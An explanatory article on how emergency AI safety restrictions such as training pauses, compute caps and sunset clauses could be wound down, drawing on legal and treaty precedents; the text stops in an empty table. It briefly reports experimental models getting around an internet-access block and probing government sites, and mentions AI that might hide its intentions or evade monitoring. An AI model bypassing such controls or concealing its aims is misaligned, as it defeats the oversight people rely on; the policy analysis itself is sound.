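# Staged and Reversible Wind-Down of Emergency AI Safety Measures

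## What emergency AI restrictions are and how they can be wound down

An emergency AI safety measure is a restriction that a government or company places on AI work because it believes the danger is acute, and intends to loosen or remove once the danger falls. Examples include pauses in training, caps on computing power and orders to withdraw a model. Winding down such a measure means relaxing it, either all at once or in stages. In a staged and reversible wind-down, the people in charge loosen the restriction one step at a time and keep the means to tighten it again.

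Most proposals for limiting AI focus on the limits and include little about how to end them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers this natural for early work, but adds that some people see the lack of agreement about how to end the limits as a barrier to any agreement.

### Models, compute and weights

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models in existence. A model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it, and some laws use that total to decide which models they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI frontier governance framework compliance era*. Compute appeals to regulators because a frontier training run needs many thousands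 of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. But it is only a rough measure of danger. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a fixed compute limit.

Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company can stop offering a model and later offer it again, because the weights stay on its servers. But once someone has stolen or published the weights, neither the company nor a government can recover every copy.

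### Kinds of restriction

A training pause stops work on new models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, halted training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after experimental models got around a block on internet access. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first large phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. It is debatable whether this delay counts as an emergency measure, but it has the same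 structure, since work stops until a standard is met.

A compute cap limits the computing power developers may use to train AI or do AI research. International caps are still proposals. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision bans the development of AI systems above a set threshold.

A deployment stop takes a finished model out of service or blocks its release. A recent example is a June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. A milder restriction allows only some people to use a model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

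Under a waiting period, developers may not use a new model to build more capable ones until a set time has passed. Anthropic has adopted one as an experiment. Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

Lifting some of these restrictions is easier to undo than lifting others. A company that opens a model to the public can close access again, provided the weights are still secure. Lifting a pause or a cap is harder to undo because it lets developers create new weights. Restoring the restriction stops them from making more models, but the finished ones still exist.

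### The five parts of a wind-down

A plan for relaxing any restriction has to specify who decides, in what order restrictions are lifted, what must be true before each step, what happens if nobody decides, and how a restriction can be reimposed.

In the company pauses of 2026, each company lifted the restriction it had imposed. This is quick, but it leaves the decision with the party that loses most from waiting. States that agreed on a shared limit would need a joint body or a voting rule to decide when to lift it. In *What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to an online debate about halting AI development, Manheim (2023) argues that any broad moratorium needs a standing mechanism for making decisions, because changes in the technology would quickly make a fixed policy outdated.

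Restrictions can be lifted gradually, by raising a cap in steps, or for one type of work at a time. OpenAI lifted them by type of work after an earlier two-week pause, which it announced in August 2026. Many of its workloads stayed on hold until it had moved them to upgraded computing environments, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Putting safety work first is easy to defend because its results help show whether the remaining work can resume. Manheim expects a moratorium to loosen one domain at a time, as safety experts agree that certain types of system are safe enough.

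The conditions for each step can be loose or strict. During the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Nobody outside the company could check whether it had met that condition. A few days later, OpenAI published a stricter standard, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, under which developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous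 for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

The people who write a restriction determine in advance, sometimes without noticing, what happens if no one can reach a decision later. Under OpenAI's August procedures, for example, monitoring tools alert staff to worrying activity by a model, and staff must pause the run at once if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Unresolved doubt therefore stops the run. A restriction with an expiry date has the opposite default, because it ends if officials cannot agree.

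To reinstate a restriction, a company can halt its own training by internal order, and OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again. Governments would need technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand, which Barnett and Scher (2025) call an "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build it before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary, and they argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want the ability to carry one out. How well such a system works depends largely on the reinstatement lag, which is the time from the return of danger to a restriction working again. This lag includes detecting the danger, deciding to act and enforcing the decision.

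### A compute cap raised in four steps

To see how these parts fit together, suppose ten governments, alarmed by a serious incident, ban any training run above 10²⁷ operations and set up a joint inspectorate to enforce the limit. They agree to raise the cap as follows.

| Step | New limit (operations) | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁷ | Inspectors have tracked every large training run for six months |
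| 2 | 4 × 10²⁷ | Outside testers have found no model at the step 1 limit that evades monitoring |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁷ | Developers have supplied safety cases that the inspectorate accepts |
| 4 | None | Two years have passed at step 3 without a serious incident |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a relaxation condition, a stated condition that loosens the restriction by one step when it is met. The entry for step 4 is also a termination condition, because meeting it ends the restriction altogether. Both terms come from Finke, who likewise imagines a cap that rises gradually until it no longer constrains anyone.

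The governments also require the inspectorate to reconsider the cap every six months, and within 14 days of any theft of model weights. These are review triggers, which are dates, measurements or events that require a named body to reconsider a restriction. A review trigger does not change the cap by itself, and the inspectorate may leave it unchanged after looking at the evidence.

The agreement also has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. In this case the date is three years after signing. Suppose that by then the cap has reached only step 2, because no developer has produced an acceptable safety case. If the governments vote to renew, the limit stays at 4 × 10²⁷. If they disagree and hold no vote, the cap ends, and developers go from step 2 to no limit without meeting either of the remaining conditions. A sunset clause can therefore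 end a cap that the relaxation conditions would keep in place, so whoever drafts the agreement has to choose whether the clause or the conditions prevail.

Suppose instead that the governments renew the agreement, developers meet the conditions and the cap ends at step 4. The governments keep employing the inspectors, keep the register of large data centres up to date and leave the law authorising the cap in force. These are examples of standby capacity, which is the legal powers, monitoring, equipment and staff kept ready so that a lifted measure can return. The governments also adopt a snapback, a rule under which lifted measures return automatically unless someone acts to stop them. Any government may report a grave danger, and 30 days later the cap returns at the step 3 level unless seven of the ten vote against it. A deadlock therefore restores the cap, instead of removing it as it did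 under the sunset clause.

Standby capacity can determine whether a reinstated cap stops an oversized run in time. Suppose the inspectorate needs 20 days to detect a new danger, the snapback takes 30, and data centres need 10 to comply, for a reinstatement lag of 60 days. A developer that begins a 90-day oversized run on the day the danger appears has to stop with a third of the work undone. If the governments have dismissed most of the inspectors to save money and detection takes 80 days, the lag grows to 120 days under the same snapback rule, and the developer finishes a month before the cap returns.

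### Three positions

Lifting a restriction too early exposes people to the danger it was meant to prevent, and may let developers create or spread models that nobody can recall. If it stays too long, people miss out on the benefits of AI, and exceptional powers remain after the reason for them has gone. Finke expects organised pressure in both directions: companies with money at stake will work to satisfy a condition for lifting a restriction regardless of the condition's purpose, and other parties may spend resources to keep a limit in place after safe development has become possible.

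People who take these risks seriously still disagree about how a restriction should end. Some would let it expire unless officials renew it, so that anyone who wants to keep the power must justify it again. Others would lift it only when developers or governments have met stated safety conditions, however long that takes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, until adequate safeguards exist, even if that takes decades.

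The third position is to turn the emergency measure into lasting rules with limits that officials can raise or lower. The forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends a scenario along these lines in *AI 2040*, where countries limit the pace of growth by capping computing power and trading the allowances. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legislation to include speed limits on self-improving AI.

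The disagreement depends largely on four questions that experience can help to answer. The first is whether temporary powers end. Emergency powers may tend to grow in a crisis and not shrink fully afterwards, and the stronger this tendency (known as the ratchet), the stronger the case for a fixed expiry date. The second is whether stages can follow the evidence, as supporters of safety conditions need them to. This is doubtful if the evidence arrives late or political pressure sets the pace. The third is whether withdrawal itself causes harm. Chips, methods or money may build up during a restriction and allow a sudden jump when it ends (an overhang), and lasting rules would avoid a single moment of release. The fourth is whether a lifted measure can return in time. If it can, officials can loosen a restriction on incomplete evidence, because a mistake lasts only as long as it takes to reinstate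 the measure. Otherwise, each loosening may be permanent and requires much better evidence.

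## The case for restrictions that expire unless renewed

People who want expiry dates on AI restrictions doubt that officials will lift them soon enough. An agency that lifts a restriction too early will take the blame for whatever follows. If it keeps the restriction too long, the people who lose out may never learn what they missed. Under a sunset clause, the restriction ends unless it is renewed, so its opponents don't have to persuade the agency to lift it.

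### Why a temporary restriction might stay

Matthew Barnett set out this fear at length in 2023, in the same online debate that Manheim contributed to. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. (The "Off Switch" proposal comes from a different Barnett.)

Some moratoriums end quickly. Barnett's examples include the voluntary halt that biologists called in 1974 on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Others become lasting restrictions. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a programme to close every plant. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which a treaty made lasting in 1963. That example is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union had resumed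 testing in 1961 and the treaty was a new agreement. He adds that a government can stop a technology without banning it. Building a nuclear plant in the United States is legal, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990.

Barnett expects an AI pause to follow the German pattern because of the burden of proof. If officials will lift the pause only when companies prove their systems safe, and if an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, companies could fail that test for decades. Each extra year also adds to the overhang of unused chips and methods, which gives officials more reason to fear lifting the pause and to postpone doing so. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Barnett foresees that either an indefinite pause will collapse and release the overhang at once, or governments will sustain it with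 increasingly draconian international pressure.

Manheim eventually conceded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. This does not address Barnett's concern, which is a pause that nobody can show to be irrelevant because the evidence needed to settle the question does not exist. *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants thought any pause would have to be temporary, since cheaper hardware and better methods will eventually let people train powerful models on ordinary computers. It describes this as only limited reassurance, noting that California has in effect stopped people building houses, which few would have predicted a century ago.

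Barnett's argument concerns laws, which outlive the alarm that produced them because repealing them takes a majority. The company pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, but they don't refute his argument, because OpenAI wanted to resume training and needed nobody's permission. Barnett preferred to avoid a pause altogether and suggested compulsory liability insurance or licences for powerful systems, not sunset clauses. Still, an expiry date is the most direct remedy for the problem he describes, because it moves the burden of proof to the people who want the restriction to continue.

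The economic historian Robert Higgs called the wider pattern a ratchet. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly through the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and took on new regulatory powers. The government gave up much of the added power afterwards, but never all of it, so each crisis started from a higher level than the one before. Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* describes several phases of the ratchet and gives a leading role to opportunists, inside and outside government, who use each phase to advance their own plans.

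Critics reply that Higgs reads the history through a particular view of the state's proper role and neglects other explanations for its growth. Voters may have kept some wartime programmes because they liked them. This objection matters for AI, where governments began with few rules of any kind. If a compute cap ends but a register of large data centres survives it, a follower of Higgs would call the register a ratchet, while someone who wants standby capacity would consider it an intended result. The ratchet argument is stronger against powers that survive without anyone choosing to keep them, which sunset clauses are meant to end.

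### Ways to write an expiry date

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the digest of Harvard's Journal of Law and Technology, Kevin Frazier recommends sunset clauses for AI law in general because rules can age badly. For example, US regulations require a long-haul trucker who stops on the road to set out warning triangles. This makes little sense for a driverless truck, but regulators have not approved the obvious substitute of warning lights on the truck itself. An expiry date would have forced someone to review the rule.

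In the simplest form, the measure ends on a set date and must be passed again to come back into force. Frazier thinks this form often suits emergencies such as pandemics, because legislators and the public may accept sweeping powers more readily if they know when those powers will end.

A second form adds a compulsory review. Lawmakers set an evaluation period and may vote on whether to continue the measure only after that period ends. They must also choose the evaluation criteria, the majority needed for renewal, and whether renewal starts another fixed period or makes the measure permanent, in which case officials would not have to justify the power again.

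Reviews of rules that have no expiry date have a mixed record. Frazier reports that between 2001 and 2006 nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 of their own regulations and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90 percent of the reviews it covered. The duty to review was much the same in both periods, so the difference probably came from how seriously each administration took it. When a rule has an expiry date, an agency that ignores the review loses the rule.

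Legislators can also skip the evaluation and just vote at regular intervals, say every six months, on whether to continue. This is quick and puts each member's position on record, but the vote becomes routine. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a remedy in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about powers for dealing with terrorism. Under his "supermajoritarian escalator", each renewal needs a larger share of the votes than the one before.

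| Period | Votes needed to continue | Share of legislators who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week or so | None: the executive acts alone | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | Half |
| Next two months | 60% | Just over 40% |
| Next two months | 70% | Just over 30% |
| Every two months after that | 80% | Just over 20% |

About seven months into the emergency, then, a fifth of the legislature plus one member can end it. Ackerman argues that a frightened majority will keep voting for emergency powers long after the need has passed, while a minority will notice sooner because its supporters are more likely to suffer from those powers. South Africa's constitution raises the threshold only once. Its National Assembly can first extend a state of emergency by simple majority, for up to three months, and needs 60 percent for every extension after that.

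The escalator suits a danger that peaks and fades better than it suits AI, where the danger may grow for years while the restriction is in force. Suppose the ten governments in the earlier example had put Ackerman's percentages in their treaty. From the seventh month, they would need eight votes to keep the compute cap, so any three governments could end it, even if the other seven had fresh evidence of danger. A developer that wanted the cap gone would need to persuade only three governments. Longer intervals, perhaps a year at each level, would help, but they would also delay the protection against the ratchet, which is the escalator's purpose.

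### Surveillance powers after 2001

Sunset clauses do not reliably end emergency powers. Congress set 16 sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to expire on December 31, 2005. In March 2006, at the first serious renewal vote, Congress made 14 of them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

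Liu (2021) traces the longer history of the remaining two sections in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*. Section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. In 2004 Congress added the "lone wolf" power, for surveillance of foreign terrorists with no known link to a group or state, and from then on it treated the three as a group. Congress extended the expiry dates at least eight times between 2005 and 2019, once for only about five weeks.

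For most of that period the deadlines had little effect. Then in 2013 journalists revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress missed the next deadline, in June 2015. The powers lapsed for a day, and the law that revived them placed new limits on surveillance. This is good evidence for sunset clauses, because without a deadline, supporters of the programme could have left the old law alone. But the deadline only helped once members knew what they were voting on, which they learned from a leak after several renewals. A legislature voting on a compute cap would also depend on what developers and inspectors chose to disclose, so a law that requires renewal votes needs to require disclosure from them too.

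The three powers finally lapsed on March 15, 2020, though few in Congress had intended it. The House had passed a renewal four days earlier, and in May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16 (JD Supra, *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*, 2020). President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the bill, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Most of the relevant law reverted to its wording of October 2001, but a grandfather clause let the government keep using the powers for investigations that had begun, or offences that had taken place, before the deadline.

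In December 2005 the House approved the renewal by 251 to 174, or 59 percent. That was enough for permanence under ordinary rules, but Ackerman's escalator would have required 80 percent four years into an emergency. The Senate's 2020 vote would have cleared 80 percent, but the powers lapsed anyway.

Other democracies have had the same range of outcomes. Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 in 2007 against renewing two police powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge. The expiry was a real decision, and Parliament reversed it in 2013 by restoring both powers. In France, by contrast, the government declared a 12-day state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament renewed it for almost two years. Shortly before it ended, parliament wrote versions of its main powers into ordinary law with a new expiry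 date, then made them permanent in 2021.

### Who holds the vote

How well an expiry date limits a power depends largely on whether the body that renews the power also uses it. The Cato Institute recounts that in 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, the oldest a banking emergency that President Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which every emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. The two houses are also meant to consider every six months whether to end it sooner.

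The National Emergencies Act sets a strict sunset on paper, but presidents can renew their own emergency powers with a short notice, and for decades Congress ignored its duty to consider ending each emergency every six months. Originally, a simple majority of both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot take legally binding action without presenting it to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, and ending an emergency against the president's wishes has since required two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

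As a result, emergencies have accumulated, and more than 40 were in force by 2025. The oldest, concerning Iran, dates from November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it every year. Many of these declarations are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and their supporters would say that the problems they address have lasted too. But when a president can renew an emergency each year with a one-page document, the renewal doesn't show whether the emergency is still justified or has been forgotten. The same would be true of a compute cap that its own regulator could renew.

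The UK Parliament rushed through the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, with a general expiry date two years later. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether to continue the Act's temporary provisions, and if it refused, ministers had 21 days to end them. Members voted to continue them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and in October 2021 they agreed without a formal count. Most of the remaining temporary provisions expired on schedule in March 2022, but ministers extended a few by up to six months.

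This sunset worked, though conditions were favourable. By early 2022 vaccines had cut the danger, and most people could see it. AI is unlikely to offer such a visible sign that the danger has fallen. The votes themselves had little effect, since members had to accept or reject the temporary provisions as a package. An escalator would not have changed the result either, because even the closest recorded vote, in March 2021, had 86 percent in favour. The Act also left out the restrictions that people felt most, because ministers made most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. A sunset clause in an AI emergency law would have the same gap if officials could impose similar restrictions under older powers, such as export controls.

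### When a measure ends by accident

A sunset clause ends a measure when nobody acts, so it can end one that most people want to keep. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has shown how easily this can happen. It protects companies from legal liability when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The act has had a sunset clause and bipartisan support, though it is neither an emergency measure nor a restriction.

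The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. On February 3 the president signed an extension that ran to September 30, 2026 and applied retroactively to the original gap, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a further stopgap keeps the law in force until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035.

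The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and will not accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A House committee had voted unanimously for a ten-year renewal. Paul's amendment has little to do with whether the law works, but the deadline gives him leverage he would not have over a permanent law. The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining.

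A lapse in an AI restriction could do more harm than the 2025 gap, which Congress could repair afterwards by making the legal protection retroactive. Six weeks without a compute cap might be long enough for a developer to finish a partly trained model. Congress could not undo that training with a later law, and it could punish the developer only if the run had been illegal at the time.

Lawmakers can soften an accidental lapse with a transition clause, which keeps existing orders in force after the law expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme, according to Michigan Public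 (2026). Collection continued after the lapse and can go on for about nine months. Lawmakers and congressional aides say a court had approved a year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the transition rules keep such an approval valid until it runs out.

The transition clause gives Congress time to correct a mistake and the executive time to look for a way round the expiry. Shortly before the lapse, two senior senators urged the secretary of state to have officials draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. A transition clause in an AI law could have the same two effects. Regulators could keep an order against a particular model in force for some months while legislators debated. They could also issue a batch of long orders in the final week, extending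 the restriction without a vote.

Of two fixed-term nuclear treaties, one became permanent and the other expired, and neither outcome came from a finding about how dangerous the weapons were. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years, which took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

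### Expiry dates in AI legislation

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, combines a restriction on AI with a sunset clause. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law, unless Congress renewed it.

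Seven years is a long time in AI, and the bill is less temporary than its expiry clause suggests. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The temporary programme is meant to produce the evidence for a permanent one. This may well be sensible, but 14 sections of the PATRIOT Act also began as temporary measures and became permanent, and anyone who supports the bill because it expires should expect the same.

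The U.S. Senate bill, which had not become law by February 2026, also has a drafting gap. Its sunset clause ends "the program", but the duty to take part in it and the ban on deploying without doing so are in a separate section with no expiry date. If Congress let the program lapse, developers would still have a duty to join something that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the duty as having lapsed too, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

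Utah has gone further and enacted a sunset. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That year the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement. This is the outcome Frazier hopes for, in which a deadline prompts lawmakers to correct a new law. But the stakes were low, and no company had much to gain from the law lapsing.

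Frazier acknowledges that these clauses can fail. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review that never happens, or the evaluation may omit critical information, and the temporary law then becomes permanent. If the criteria for renewal are vague, companies cannot tell whether to adapt to the law or wait for it to expire. He suggests that researchers develop objective criteria and that university centres carry out the evaluations. He also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. These would suit a planned testing programme better than an emergency halt, which would be of little use if delayed until the regulator had hired staff.

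### Preparing for the date

Finke raises a drawback of fixed time limits, which is that developers can prepare for the expiry date. If they are confident that governments will not renew an agreement, they can spend its last months preparing to expand, so that the limit ends with a surge. A short pause might not even delay them. *Pause For Thought* notes that companies probably need more than six months of preliminary work before they train their next large model, so they could do that work during a six-month pause and lose nothing.

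One reply is that developers rarely know whether a restriction will end on its expiry date, and preparing for its end is expensive if it continues. Suppose a company would have to spend $1 billion on chips that sit idle under a cap, and would gain $4 billion from a head start if the cap ended. The purchase pays off on average if the company puts the chance of expiry above 25 percent. Governments can therefore discourage stockpiling by making renewal look likely. But this conflicts with the case for sunsets, because an expiry date protects against the ratchet only if people believe the measure might end, and that belief gives developers more reason to prepare.

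Governments could instead restrict the preparations as well as training runs, for example by limiting chip purchases or data centre construction. Finke mentions that an agreement might have to widen in this way and would then be harder to enforce. It would also intervene more in the economy, which people who worry about the ratchet want to avoid.

A third option is to loosen the restriction gradually instead of ending it on a single date. In the earlier example, the failure to renew removed a limit of 4 × 10²⁷ operations overnight. The governments could have agreed that, without a renewal, the limit would double every six months. A company with enough chips for a run of 3.2 × 10²⁸ operations would then have to wait 18 months to use them all, and inspectors could study the models trained under each limit before the next doubling. The drawback is that a restriction nobody voted to keep would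 last longer.

Renewal would still be contested. Finke expects the expiry date to become a rallying point for anyone who wants to influence the decision. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that the question of when to lift it would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. She also expected countries outside a pause to catch up, which would increase pressure to lift it quickly instead of gradually. A fixed date concentrates these pressures on one vote. Opponents of a restriction then know when they will be heard, but events in the month before the vote, good or bad, can outweigh years of evidence.

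Finke partly answers this by using the fixed term only as a stopgap while governments work out better conditions for relaxing the limits. The five-year term in his proposed treaty works this way.

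## The case for lifting restrictions only when safety conditions are met

Supporters of safety conditions object to expiry dates because a date has no connection with the danger. If governments halt AI development because nobody can control the next generation of models, waiting three years will not by itself make those models controllable. Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, would lift it only once there was "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe, and they are prepared for this to take centuries.

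A condition for lifting restrictions is hard to write because it has to track the danger closely, and people who disagree about AI have to be able to tell when someone has met it. Most proposals meet one of these requirements better than the other.

### Campaigns and bills

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It rejects fixed terms, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in a 2023 open letter. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group concedes that companies that care less about safety could catch up with the leaders during a fixed pause. It thinks a conditional pause avoids this problem because companies that caught up still could not build unsafe systems.

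PauseAI also considers the risk that a pause might last too long, and proposes to address it by stating clearly when development should resume. But it gives two different conditions. One is a broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The other, much stricter, is that "provably safe" AI has become possible. If experts agreed that a system was safe enough without being able to prove it, as they do with aircraft, the pause would end under the first condition but continue under the second.

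Two US bills from 2026 use conditions that are easier to check. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers enact protections against the dangers of AI. In September, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. (The separate ban on superintelligence in the same bill is permanent.)

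It is easy to check whether an agency exists and has published rules, but this does not show that AI is safe, and a new agency could issue weak rules within months. The bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to get federal approval before they deploy advanced systems once the pause ends. The real judgement about safety would therefore come after the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

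### Pausing after a failed test

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers use tests to decide both when to pause and when to resume. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and publishes no related research.
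3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for resuming work harder to pass than the test that started the pause. Suppose a model fails when it completes 20 percent of the tasks in a weapons test. If work could resume at 19 percent, a developer might make a trivial adjustment, resume, and fail again a week later. Requiring less than 5 percent on several different tests would leave a margin for error.

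Those percentages are invented, because Alaga and Schuett leave the thresholds to later research. They expect the decision to require discretion, so it matters a great deal who makes it. In their voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, and those whose models did not fail will probably want to resume first. In a second version, the developers decide together, which may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. In a third, an auditor that tests every company's models decides, and in a fourth, a government regulator decides with the auditor's advice. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor especially promising, and think the law should eventually require pauses. In an expert survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement on when to resume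 is probably harder to reach.

Some companies have voluntarily made similar promises. Meta has pledged to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that it cannot reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this pledge half marks, partly because Meta says too little about how it would stop and contain the model. Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. According to the campaign website *Do not accept*, Anthropic dropped that promise in 2026, saying that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead.

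A coordinated scheme would remove that excuse if companies joined it. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in early 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if others took part, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

### A treaty with no end date

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the starting cap in the ten-government example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The report that accompanies the treaty suggests four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

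- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous AI.
- The world has set up a single, globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

Finke takes up the last three as candidates for a future agreement. None of the four conditions appears in the treaty text. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration, and either the United States or China, the first members of its Executive Council, could veto a change to the limits. The Council would hold a review conference every three years, but the conference would not have to consider the four conditions. In practice, the restrictions would end when both governments wanted them to. This protects the limits if one government suddenly changes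 its mind, but it also lets either government keep them long after the other has concluded that the danger is over.

Even without an expiry date, this treaty's limits on computing power could become less effective over time. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a model trained at the limit could match one that needs 27 times as much computing power today. To prevent this, the draft treaty also bans research into better training methods, and a technical body would test new models to see whether the limits needed changing.

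A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After it left, the other members could still sabotage its AI projects or, as a last resort, attack them.

### How existing treaties end

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. These treaties provide for countries that want to leave early, but none includes criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end.

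| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
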